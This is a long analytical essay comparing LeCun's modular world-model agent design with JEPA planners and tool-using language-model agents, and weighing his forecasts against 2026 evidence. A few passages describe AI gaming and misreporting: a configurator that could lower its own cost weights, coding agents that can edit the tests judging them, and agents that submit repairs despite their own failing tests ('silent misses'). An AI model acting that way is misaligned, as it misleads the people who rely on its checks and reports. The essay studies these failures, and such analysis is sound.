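HWM and H-JEPA find subgoals by searching with a higher-level world model, but they need an image of the final goal. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, instead train a network to predict what should happen next in a named task. Their system learns from two separate kinds of data. The world model $P$ learns from noisy recordings that include actions but no task labels or rewards. The subgoal predictor $G$ learns from demonstrations that include the name of the task $c$ but no actions. Given the current latent state $z_t$, the two work together as follows:

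$$(g_1, g_2, g_3) = G(z_t, c), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \| P(z_t, a) - g_1 \|^2$$

$G$ predicts three subgoals, which are future states at equal intervals, and the planner uses CEM to search for actions that lead to the first. The agent carries out those actions, which take 15 to 25 time steps, and then $G$ predicts new subgoals. One version of $G$ predicts a single sequence of subgoals. The other uses diffusion, a method that turns random noise into samples, to propose four sequences, and the agent follows the one whose first subgoal the planner can get closest to.

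The team tested FF-JEPA on Push-T, on ten tasks for a robot arm in one simulated kitchen scene (LIBERO-Goal), and on a new benchmark called Basement. In Basement, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to one of 20 named objects in a 3D reconstruction of a real building. One baseline, Diffusion Policy, imitated the same demonstrations with their actions included. The other two, a plain planner and HWM, used FF-JEPA's world model and received a goal image but no demonstrations.

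| Method | Push-T, share of target area covered | LIBERO-Goal, success | Basement, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.86 | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Plain planner | 0.15 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| HWM | 0.41 | 5.3% | 29.3% |
| FF-JEPA, single prediction | 0.82 | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| FF-JEPA, four samples | 0.76 | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The two goal-image planners started from different positions on LIBERO-Goal, so their scores there are not directly comparable with the rest. But the gap is very large, and FF-JEPA's performance also fell much less as Masip and colleagues moved the goal further away. It kept a good part of its ability when trained on a tenth of the demonstrations, which meant one to seven per task on LIBERO-Goal. All the results come from simulation, with two random seeds.

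Good subgoals can't make up for a poor representation. FF-JEPA succeeded in 89.0% of LIBERO-Goal trials using a world model trained with inverse dynamics, but in only 6.8% using one trained with SIGReg. A linear function couldn't recover the positions of the objects from the SIGReg model's latent state.

The people who gave the demonstrations determined the order of the steps, and $G$ learned to reproduce it. The agent uses its own cost only to pick one of the four samples, and that cost measures how closely the planner can approach the next subgoal, not whether the subgoal is sensible. In Basement, drawing one sample worked as well as choosing among four (91.8% against 90.7%). Sampling helped because it let the robot try again when it got stuck against a wall. The single-prediction version kept repeating the same subgoal, while the sampling version eventually drew one that led away from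 the wall.

FF-JEPA is good evidence that an agent can learn subgoals by watching. But its task names come from fixed lists of 10 for LIBERO-Goal and 20 for Basement, so it has not been tested on splitting up a task that nobody has demonstrated.

### Language models that name the steps

Some robot systems choose from a list of skills that their designers wrote. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) describes a small network that selects a skill and a rule that moves on to the next milestone when the latent state is close enough to the current milestone. The system succeeded in 40.0% of 200 trials on LIBERO-10, a set of longer simulated tasks. Each task had only one goal image, so the trials did not test the milestone rule.

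A language model doesn't need such a rule, because it was trained on many descriptions of how people do things. In Google's SayCan, from 2022, a language model scored how useful each available skill would be for an instruction. SayCan multiplied this score by a learned estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed at the skill from its current position, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product. In the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, a single model names the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. Physical Intelligence has tested it on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

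*RACAS* (2026) gives language models control of the whole loop. At each step, one model writes a question about the scene, and other models answer it from the camera images. The first model then picks an action for the robot, and another updates a written memory. The system therefore configures its own perception, whereas a person writes the query for ConfigWM. Moving RACAS to a different robot requires new prompt files but no changes to the control logic.

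In software, *ToolSelf* (2026) is even closer in form to LeCun's module. Its configuration generator is a language model that sets the next subgoal, the strategy, the available tools, the relevant knowledge and how much of the history to keep.

| System | What determines the order of steps | Role of the agent's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| FF-JEPA | A predictor that imitates demonstrations | Chooses among sampled subgoals |
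| Vision-Predictor-Action | A fixed sequence of milestones | None |
| SayCan | A language model and estimates of success | Success estimates favour skills that are likely to work |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | A network trained partly on steps that people labelled | None |
| *RACAS* | A language model, one step at a time | None |

SayCan comes closest to learning the order of steps from the robot's own experience. It estimates whether a skill will succeed, so it can avoid trying to pick up a sponge that is out of reach. But it estimates this for one skill at a time, and the language model still has to supply the order, such as picking up the sponge before wiping. The planner that Chen and colleagues built at Meta chooses among whole written plans by minimizing a learned cost, but that cost reflects the order of steps in other people's videos.

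### Making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen

If a robot had to make tea in a house it had never entered, its configurator would have to change settings in all five other modules at each stage.

| Stage | Perception | World model | Cost | Actor | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a kettle | Look for kettles and cupboard doors | Several guesses about what is behind each door | High until a kettle is in view | Walking and opening doors | Which cupboards it has searched |
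| Fill it | Track the water level | Flowing water, a second or two ahead | Distance from the right level; spills | Holding a weight steady | Where the kettle's base is |
| Boil it | Watch for steam and the switch | Temperature, minutes ahead | High until the water boils; contact with hot metal | Waiting, or starting another stage | When it switched the kettle on |
| Find tea and a cup | Read labels in a cluttered drawer | What lies under other objects | High until both are on the counter | Moving small objects aside | Where it left the cup |
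| Pour | Follow the stream and the rim of the cup | Liquid, a fraction of a second ahead | Overflow; hot water near a hand | Slow movements of the wrist | How much water is already in the cup |

No fixed list of stages would be enough. If the house has no kettle, the robot has to heat the water in a saucepan, which changes most of the later settings. A language model can easily suggest the saucepan. FF-JEPA could do so only if a demonstration had included one, and ConfigWM would need a picture of the finished tea in that kitchen.

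A sensible cook looks for the tea while the water heats. LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can't plan the search and model the kettle at the same time. A simple Mode-1 policy that reacts to steam could handle the kettle, but the configurator would have to set up that policy beforehand and determine when to interrupt the search.

Learning all this from the agent's own costs alone would be very slow. With ten possible subgoals at each of eight stages, there are 100 million possible sequences, and trying them all at ten minutes each would take the robot about 1,900 years. A good world model could replace most of these attempts with imagined ones, but it would have to predict the whole sequence, including what is in the cupboards. Learning the order from demonstrations or text avoids most of this search, which is probably why every system above does it.

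Training on costs has another difficulty, which is that the configurator sets the weights of the cost terms. If training rewards it for lowering the weighted total, it can do so by reducing the weights. Its builders would have to judge it by a cost it can't change. The task embeddings in TD-MPC2 avoid this problem because they are trained to predict rewards that come from outside the agent.

### All six modules in one system

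As of December 2026, no public system appears to combine all six modules the way LeCun specified. *ARYA* (2026) lists the six, but as background to its own architecture, which builds physical constraints into the world model.

The multitask version of TD-MPC2 (2023), which covers 80 simulated control tasks, may come closest to the full architecture. On a generous functional reading, it has at least part of each of the six modules. Its task embeddings do the half of the configurator's work that involves tuning the other modules to the task. But it has no hard-wired intrinsic cost, no memory it can consult while acting, and no way to set its own subgoals. FF-JEPA produces subgoals, but it also lacks an intrinsic cost and a lasting memory.

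LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has not publicly shown a complete agent either. Pascale Fung, who co-founded AMI and co-wrote ConfigWM, spoke about such agents at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. According to 雷峰网's edited transcript, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she said that a household robot must break a request such as "clean my room" into subtasks and then into motor movements, and must remember what it has already done. The article credits her and LeCun's team with V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and VL-JEPA, a model that connects vision with language. These models mostly provide perception and a world model.

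AMI may have built more than it has shown. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

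## Whether tool-using language-model agents already have these modules

Tool-using language-model agents are already in daily use. Each combines a large language model, which is a network trained to continue text, with an ordinary program that lets the model act. The model reads a task, such as repairing some software, and usually writes a short plan. It then outputs a tool request, such as a command to open a file. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. On longer jobs, the model also keeps notes in files, hands parts of the work to other instances of itself, and runs tests to check the result.

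*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) proposes a general framework for describing language-model agents. It borrows from older designs for a complete mind, such as Soar, in which hand-written rules act on a working memory. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the framework adds a working memory for current goals and observations, and long-term stores for past episodes, facts and skills. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it.

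This is close to LeCun's Mode-2, except that the framework has no separate world model. The language model predicts an action's result only as one way of evaluating the action. Many early agents skipped evaluation. Of five agents that Sumers and colleagues compare, only Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects actions. ReAct, on which the simple loop above is based, only proposes actions, and the program carries out whatever it proposes.

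Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight agent runtimes and 42 specialised systems. They found that adaptive memory, recovery from failure and resource scheduling each work in some modern system, but that the links between them are often missing. For example, no system they reviewed fully connects its uncertainty to decisions about how much computation to use and when to stop. They also warn that a shared name is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since a component called "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log, a searchable store or a library of skills.

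### Fixing one failing test

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a software project in which one of 242 tests fails because a function called `parse()` misreads dates. Three other parts of the program call the same function. An agent might repair it as follows, with LeCun's name for each job.

1. Configurator. The instructions at the top of the text tell the model that it is a programmer and list its tools. Its own plan (find the cause, change the code, run the tests) then sets the subgoals.
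2. Perception. The program supplies the error message and the source files, and the network turns them into vectors.
3. Short-term memory. The text so far, called the context, retains the plan and every file the model has opened. Notes hold what no longer fits.
4. Actor. The model proposes to change what `parse()` returns.
5. World model. A careful model works out that the three callers rely on the old output and would break.
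6. Cost. The agent runs the tests and counts the failures.

The agent depends heavily on the written context. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) used 80 simulated household tasks and found that the trace of a plan in the network's hidden states was about four times weaker at the second action than at the first. An agent that couldn't reread its plan might soon lose track of it.

The ordinary loop doesn't require the fifth step. In Ge and colleagues' example, an agent that omits it changes the output, sees the target test pass and submits the repair, although another test now fails. An agent that forecasts the side effects adds a default value instead, and all 242 tests pass. But an agent could also make the bad edit, run all the tests, notice the damage and undo it. This kind of trial is easy in software, and agents use it often. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per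 task in 7,745 public records of agents at work. A robot that pours from a teapot to find out whether it is too full can't undo the spill.

### The arguments for and against

The argument that these agents already have LeCun's modules rests on three premises:

- Some part of the agent does each module's job, as in the repair above.
- A prompt can configure the agent more flexibly than anything in JEPA planners can.
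- Reinforcement learning supplies a cost, because developers reward the model in training when, for instance, its code passes a set of tests.

The second premise is the strongest. FF-JEPA chooses from a fixed list of task names, and ConfigWM's query affects only perception. But one sentence in a language model's prompt can change the task, the permitted tools, the details to look for and the standard of success without changing the network's weights. LeCun suggested the same mechanism, adding input tokens to a transformer.

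Opponents can answer with three premises. One is that a single network plays most of the roles, so a model that misunderstands `parse()` will probably misjudge its own repair too. Designers can separate the roles. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the Modular Agentic Planner, which has six modules for jobs such as proposing actions, predicting states and looking for errors, and a tree search to choose among actions. But each module is still a language model, so the modules may make the same mistakes even with separate prompts.

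The next premise is that the agent minimizes no separate cost while it works. The reward is used to change the weights during training and is normally absent afterwards. The agent's own tests are the closest thing to a run-time cost, but they don't control the agent the way the energy controls a planner. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents ran tests in 99.7% of first attempts, but "silent misses", submissions that later failed the grader's tests, were no less common when the last test run had passed. In at least 43 of 300 silent misses, the agent's own tests had already revealed a failure that the grader later found, and the agent still described that test as failing when it last mentioned it. A planner built to minimize failing tests would have kept searching, at least until it ran out of time.

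Failures on the available tests may also be the wrong thing for an agent to minimize. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) evaluates 11 models and counts a repair as successful only if it also avoids a defect that the project's developers had to fix later. According to the paper's full title, the agents don't catch their own bugs.

The remaining premise is that agents often find out what an action does by taking it instead of predicting the result. Ge and colleagues write that "most existing coding agents never look ahead". This premise matters most for LeCun's claim that machines need a world model.

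### What the network represents

Researchers can look for predictions inside a network with a probe, a simple function trained to read some fact about the world from the network's activations. As *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, they also need to intervene on those activations, since a network may contain information that doesn't affect its output.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained probes to read from an agent's hidden states whether its current code compiles and passes its tests. Given a correct program and a faulty one, the best probe would rank the correct one higher 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Probes could also predict the outcome of an edit better than chance up to 25 steps before the agent made it. These results suggest that coding agents sometimes look ahead, although some of the early predictions could come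 from detecting that a bug is hard, which requires no forecast of the particular edit.

The evidence from interventions is less favourable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, in a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes could identify its position to within one square in 95.5% of unfamiliar states, and could always tell whether it had the key. The researchers also inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state, then measured how much value each action lost compared with the best action for the state the probes had found. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probes had become less accurate. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its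 way and still walked into it.

When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the model's reasoning from one decision into another, its choice followed the inserted text. Editing the model's activations gave them little control over its action. In this model, at least, the written reasoning seems to influence behaviour more than the state that probes can read.

Most of these findings concern the present state of the world, whereas LeCun's world model has to predict the next one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent's choices must contain such predictions. Suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ successive subgoals and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, one can recover an estimate $\hat P$ from the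 agent's choices alone, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and at most 0.06 when $n$ is 201. The proof has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as making an action succeed more than $k$ times in $n$ tries or making it succeed at most $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of $k$ at which its choice changes shows its estimate of the action's probability of success.

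The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent fully observes, whose rules never change and where every state is reachable from every other. A program with undiscovered bugs doesn't fit this description, though a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. The original theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. More importantly for LeCun's design, it shows that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent consults it before acting, so a Mode-1 policy that never searched could satisfy the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is now used loosely enough to include even policies. If every competent policy counts, the term no longer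 distinguishes agents that plan from those that don't.

### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to give a language model a situation and an action and have it predict what happens next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this in five text environments. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real result in two of them, household tasks and online shopping.

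| Model | Household | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on recorded interactions | 99.9% | 79.1% |

If errors were independent, a model that is right 77% of the time would get ten steps in a row right only 7% of the time, while the small trained model would do so about 99% of the time. Its advantage therefore matters far more for planning than for a single prediction.

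Li and colleagues also had agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working there from the start. In the shop the figure was 67%, because the model had to generate the search results itself. Starting from real search results raised the figure for one agent, GPT-4o, from 56% to nearly 100%.

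*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, extended such tests to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software projects and phone screens. A language model compared each prediction with the real result and graded it out of 100. The team's 397-billion-parameter model, trained for simulation, scored 58.7. The same base model scored 54.7 without that training, and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. General models can thus simulate these environments about as well as a specialist, but no model came close to a perfect score. The best score was 68.5 for software but only 37.8 for web search, where a model cannot work out a page's contents by reasoning.

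An imperfect simulator can still be useful for practice. The Qwen team trained agents on simulated searches designed to expose their weaknesses, for example by returning incomplete answers. The agents practised inside a model, as Dreamer does, but in text. They scored 50.3% on search tasks, while agents trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%.

But better prediction doesn't necessarily make a better agent. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model on step-by-step records of running programs. Its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training as an agent, its success rate at repairing real software was 18.4%, compared with 18.6% for a version trained without those records.

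### Choosing actions by their predicted results

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, separated the quality of the predictions from the ability to use them. They let nine models try actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving through a house and pushing boxes in a puzzle.

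| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, although its predictions were perfect. The models often tried the same action repeatedly or kept replanning without making progress. When Qian and colleagues made them simulate every action first, average success fell further on every kind of task. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may use a simulator better, since GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. A JEPA planner avoids the problem because its program always runs the search and compares the results.

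A language agent benefits more when its program likewise determines how it uses the predictions. In the shopping task, where a purchase is final, Li and colleagues let the agent buy only if the trained simulator predicted that the purchase would succeed. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%.

Training can also make prediction part of the policy. Before each action, Ge and colleagues' agent writes down whether it expects the next check to pass and whether it trusts that forecast. In training, a correct trusted forecast earns a reward $\alpha$ and a wrong one costs

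$$\gamma = \alpha\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is a target accuracy. If $q$ is 0.8, a wrong forecast costs four times what a right one earns, so trusting a forecast pays only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. While working, if the agent distrusts its forecast or expects failure, it generates alternative actions, forecasts the result of each and executes the most promising one.

Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during this training. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 25.0% to 57.2%. The same kind of reinforcement learning without forecasts reached 51.0%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone and about six percentage points came from learning to predict. This is planning in LeCun's sense, but the agent forecasts only one action ahead and predicts little more than whether a test will pass.

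Longer forecasts are harder. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) has a model predict a web agent's entire path to success or failure, but instructs it to be more tentative about later steps. *ProAct* (2026) reports that small errors accumulate quickly when language models simulate several steps. To address this, it runs a tree search in the real environment and trains the model on what the search finds. MuZero also trained its policy on search results, though its search used a learned model. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), the agent predicts the next state, acts, and then tries to infer from the observed change which action it took. PLDM's training uses the same inverse-dynamics check.

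### How the agents compare with the 2022 design

| Module | Functional standard | Specification standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Built for text and screens | Not built: the same network also plans and acts |
| World model | Built, though agents often act without consulting it | Half met: learns largely from recorded text and can sample several futures, but predicts words and passes no gradients to actions |
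| Cost | Partly built: tests and the model's own judgement | Not built: no immutable intrinsic cost, and no critic that predicts one |
| Actor | Built | Partly built: a strong policy, but usually no search through predicted futures |
| Short-term memory | Built: context and notes | Partly built: attention reads the context much as LeCun's memory works, but nothing stores costs for a critic |
| Configurator | Built: prompts and the model's own plans | Closest to the design: added tokens change what the network does, but within one network |

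The hardest tasks supporting the functional verdicts are repairs to large, real software projects, and agents now complete considerably longer software jobs too. The evidence is weakest for the cost module, because a coding agent can often edit the tests used to evaluate it, whereas LeCun wanted a cost that the agent couldn't change.

The assembly as a whole does not meet the specification standard. After the model chooses a command, a separate program runs it and returns text, and no gradient can pass from the test results back through that program to the command. LeCun introduced a differentiable world model to provide this gradient path. Language agents instead run the command and read the result, which works well as long as mistakes are easy to undo.

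## Forecasts that world models would replace language models

LeCun expects agents that predict the result of a command to replace agents that run it to see what happens. He gave a timeline at Davos in January 2025, saying that large language models had a shelf life of "probably three to five years" and that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". The World Economic Forum's transcript garbles his next few words, but he evidently added that he meant their use as the central component of an AI system. Later in the session he said, without that qualification, that language models would not be with us in five years.

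LeCun said intelligent behaviour requires four things that language models could not do: understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason, and plan complex tasks. He expected a new kind of architecture to do them within three to five years if his team's work progressed as quickly as he hoped.

One of his reasons is a calculation about data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which a person would need several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second:

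$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still comparing the bytes a toddler takes in with the bytes a language model trains on at a conference in Paris in July 2026. But people who are blind from birth take in far fewer bytes and think as well as anyone else, so the byte count is a poor guide to how much data intelligence needs. The leading models also no longer learn from text alone, since they train on images and practise tasks by trial and error.

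### The forecasts and their dates

LeCun made a bolder forecast on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, before the paper came out. He said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

| Date | Forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Language models will never learn that the object moves with the table | No date | Wrong; they answer such questions easily |
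| January 2025 | Nobody will reach human-level AI within two years | January 2027 | Very likely right |
| January 2025 | A new kind of AI architecture will emerge | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open |
| January 2025 | Nobody sensible will build an AI system around a language model | January 2030 | Open, with most of the evidence against it |
| January 2025 | The coming decade may be the decade of robotics | About 2035 | Open |

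The forecasts for 2028 to 2030 combine three claims, and each could turn out true or false without the others.

- Language models will stall. This would be true if their performance on hard, realistic tasks levelled off before January 2030 and stayed level for several generations of models.
- Joint-embedding models will overtake them. This would be true if, by January 2030, the leading AI systems had a JEPA or something like it at their centre, and used a language model for little more than handling words.
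- Machines will lack physical competence until then. This has no date of its own. It fails as soon as a robot without such a world model can do ordinary housework in homes it has never seen, or a car without one can drive wherever a person can.

LeCun mostly argued that something better would replace language models. That could happen even if language models kept improving, and they could also stop improving before any JEPA model was ready to replace them.

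### Have language models stalled?

The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, two months after LeCun spoke, the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach roughly 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, by January 2028, and a figure far below that would be the first real sign of a stall.

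The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time.

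Software tasks suit language models, so a broader test is more informative. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

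LeCun's claim that language models could not reason now looks like his least accurate. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day they had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Anthropic reports that its newest Claude model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

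LeCun's forecast was about what would be at the centre of these systems, and the language model is still there. A defender of LeCun could argue that they are no longer plain language models, because they have learned by reinforcement and can use tools. At Davos he dismissed such additions as warts that developers were bolting on, but they have turned out to matter a great deal.

Progress may even have sped up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes a METR assessment of research at Anthropic. The assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of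 the evidence that METR found most informative.

LeCun's case is stronger for work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

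These results could support a narrower forecast that language models will level off on tasks a program can't mark. That would fit LeCun's view that they do well in language, code and mathematics because those domains consist of discrete symbols. However, the projects in the Remote Labor Index aren't marked automatically either, and the best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Language models remain weak at some kinds of judgement, but none of the 2026 evidence suggests that they have stopped improving.

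### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Two months later he complained that the AI industry was "completely LLM-pilled" (Fortune, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, which implies that the new investors own about 23% of it. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions led the round, according to The Sociable. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Temasek also invested.

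AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, came from Nabla, which makes AI assistants for clinicians. There he saw how risky it is in medicine to use language models that invent facts. Nabla's board supported his move to AMI in exchange for "privileged access" to AMI's world models, according to the company profile *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*.

The published research is substantial for such a young effort. In 2026 LeCun and his co-authors produced hierarchical planners, a proof of when a JEPA recovers the true state of its world, and methods that make gradient planning work. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) concludes that preprints from his circle in late May justified the JEPA training target but showed that current models are brittle.

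In October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero compared a small model with a language model 660 times its size and argued that the small one, trained on suitable data, represents the world better. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, says this may be the proof that size does not make a language model good. But the comparison is evidence about representations, and Singh's maze planner showed that a good representation does not guarantee a capable agent.

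AMI has no public product. According to ClawBeat, even companies such as Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, know little about how the developers will use it. ClawBeat describes the secrecy as a way to avoid attracting rivals, and reports that AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. In *Verticals Lock Up AMI Moat*, the investor-research site Sacra expects AMI to offer an interface for developers and versions that customers can run on their own machines.

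JEPAs have not overtaken language models at any job people now use language models for. However, AMI has barely had a year and has only a billion dollars. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that investors are committing trillions to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The lack of a product is therefore weak evidence about whether the architecture could work, and is better explained by how early it is. The window LeCun gave opens in 13 months, and even a very good JEPA would then need time to displace systems that more than a billion people already use.

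Other researchers share his impatience. The Associated Press story begins with Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to found Overworld, a company that builds world models. "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research," he said in June. "Now it's just applications." Four months later, a language-model lab resolved the local smoothing conjecture. Castricato may still be right that the basic method has stopped changing, but the results have continued to improve.

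### Robots, cars and a house cat

At Davos in 2025, LeCun said that AI could pass the bar exam but no robot could do what a cat can. A year later, according to Fortune, he said that AI's failure to deal with the real world is "the reason we don't have domestic robots" or level-five self-driving cars. In July 2026, he told his critics that robots still fell short of a house cat.

He is right about the cat, since no robot can walk into a strange house, jump onto a shelf between the ornaments and catch a moth. But the comparison is an awkward test for a forecast, because robots already do useful things that no cat can, such as folding clothes and wiping counters, though slowly and not very reliably. Housework in an unfamiliar home is a better test, and robots don't pass it yet either. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ has cleaned some unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but it does badly on tasks that require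 memory.

Level five means a car can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a competent person could handle. Level four means driving without a person within a limited area, which Waymo's taxis have done commercially for years. LeCun's statement is correct as he worded it, but it arguably gives too little credit to those taxis.

Language models have meanwhile begun to get robots working. In August 2025, Anthropic had staff who were not roboticists program an off-the-shelf robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 helped one of the two teams, but it got stuck connecting to the robot when it tried the tasks alone. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on every task the participants had completed. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) add in *Project Fetch* that this is far from solving robotics. The experiment shows that some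 of the difficulty of robotics lies in software, where language models improve fastest, but it shows little about touch or balance, because connecting to a robot and programming it is mostly software work.

The companies that compete to control or train robots use several kinds of model, and few of them use JEPAs.

| Approach | Example | Use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ from Physical Intelligence | Household tasks in test homes |
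| General control software for many robots | Skild's Brain | Paid work in security, construction, delivery, warehouses and factories |
| Generative world model for driving | Wayve's GAIA-3 | Checking driving systems in repeatable dangerous situations |
| Driving simulator | Waabi World | Testing the company's own automated driver |
| Generator of 3D worlds | World Labs' Marble | A public product with a price list |
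| JEPA planner | HWM, RoboJEPA | Tabletop experiments in laboratories |

Skild said in January 2026 that its revenue had reached about $30 million within months, according to Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data*. Every robot that Skild's customers use also sends back performance data, which improves the next version. AMI has no comparable data source yet and will depend on its partners for data.

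Most of the world models in the table also serve a different purpose from the one in LeCun's design. Wayve and Waabi use theirs to test a driving system, whereas LeCun wants the system itself to consult a world model before it acts. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* says world models appeal to roboticists mainly as a source of cheap data, because collecting enough in the real world is very expensive or impossible. A robot that had practised in a simulated kitchen could then work in a real one in Mode-1, using only a policy and not consulting a world model.

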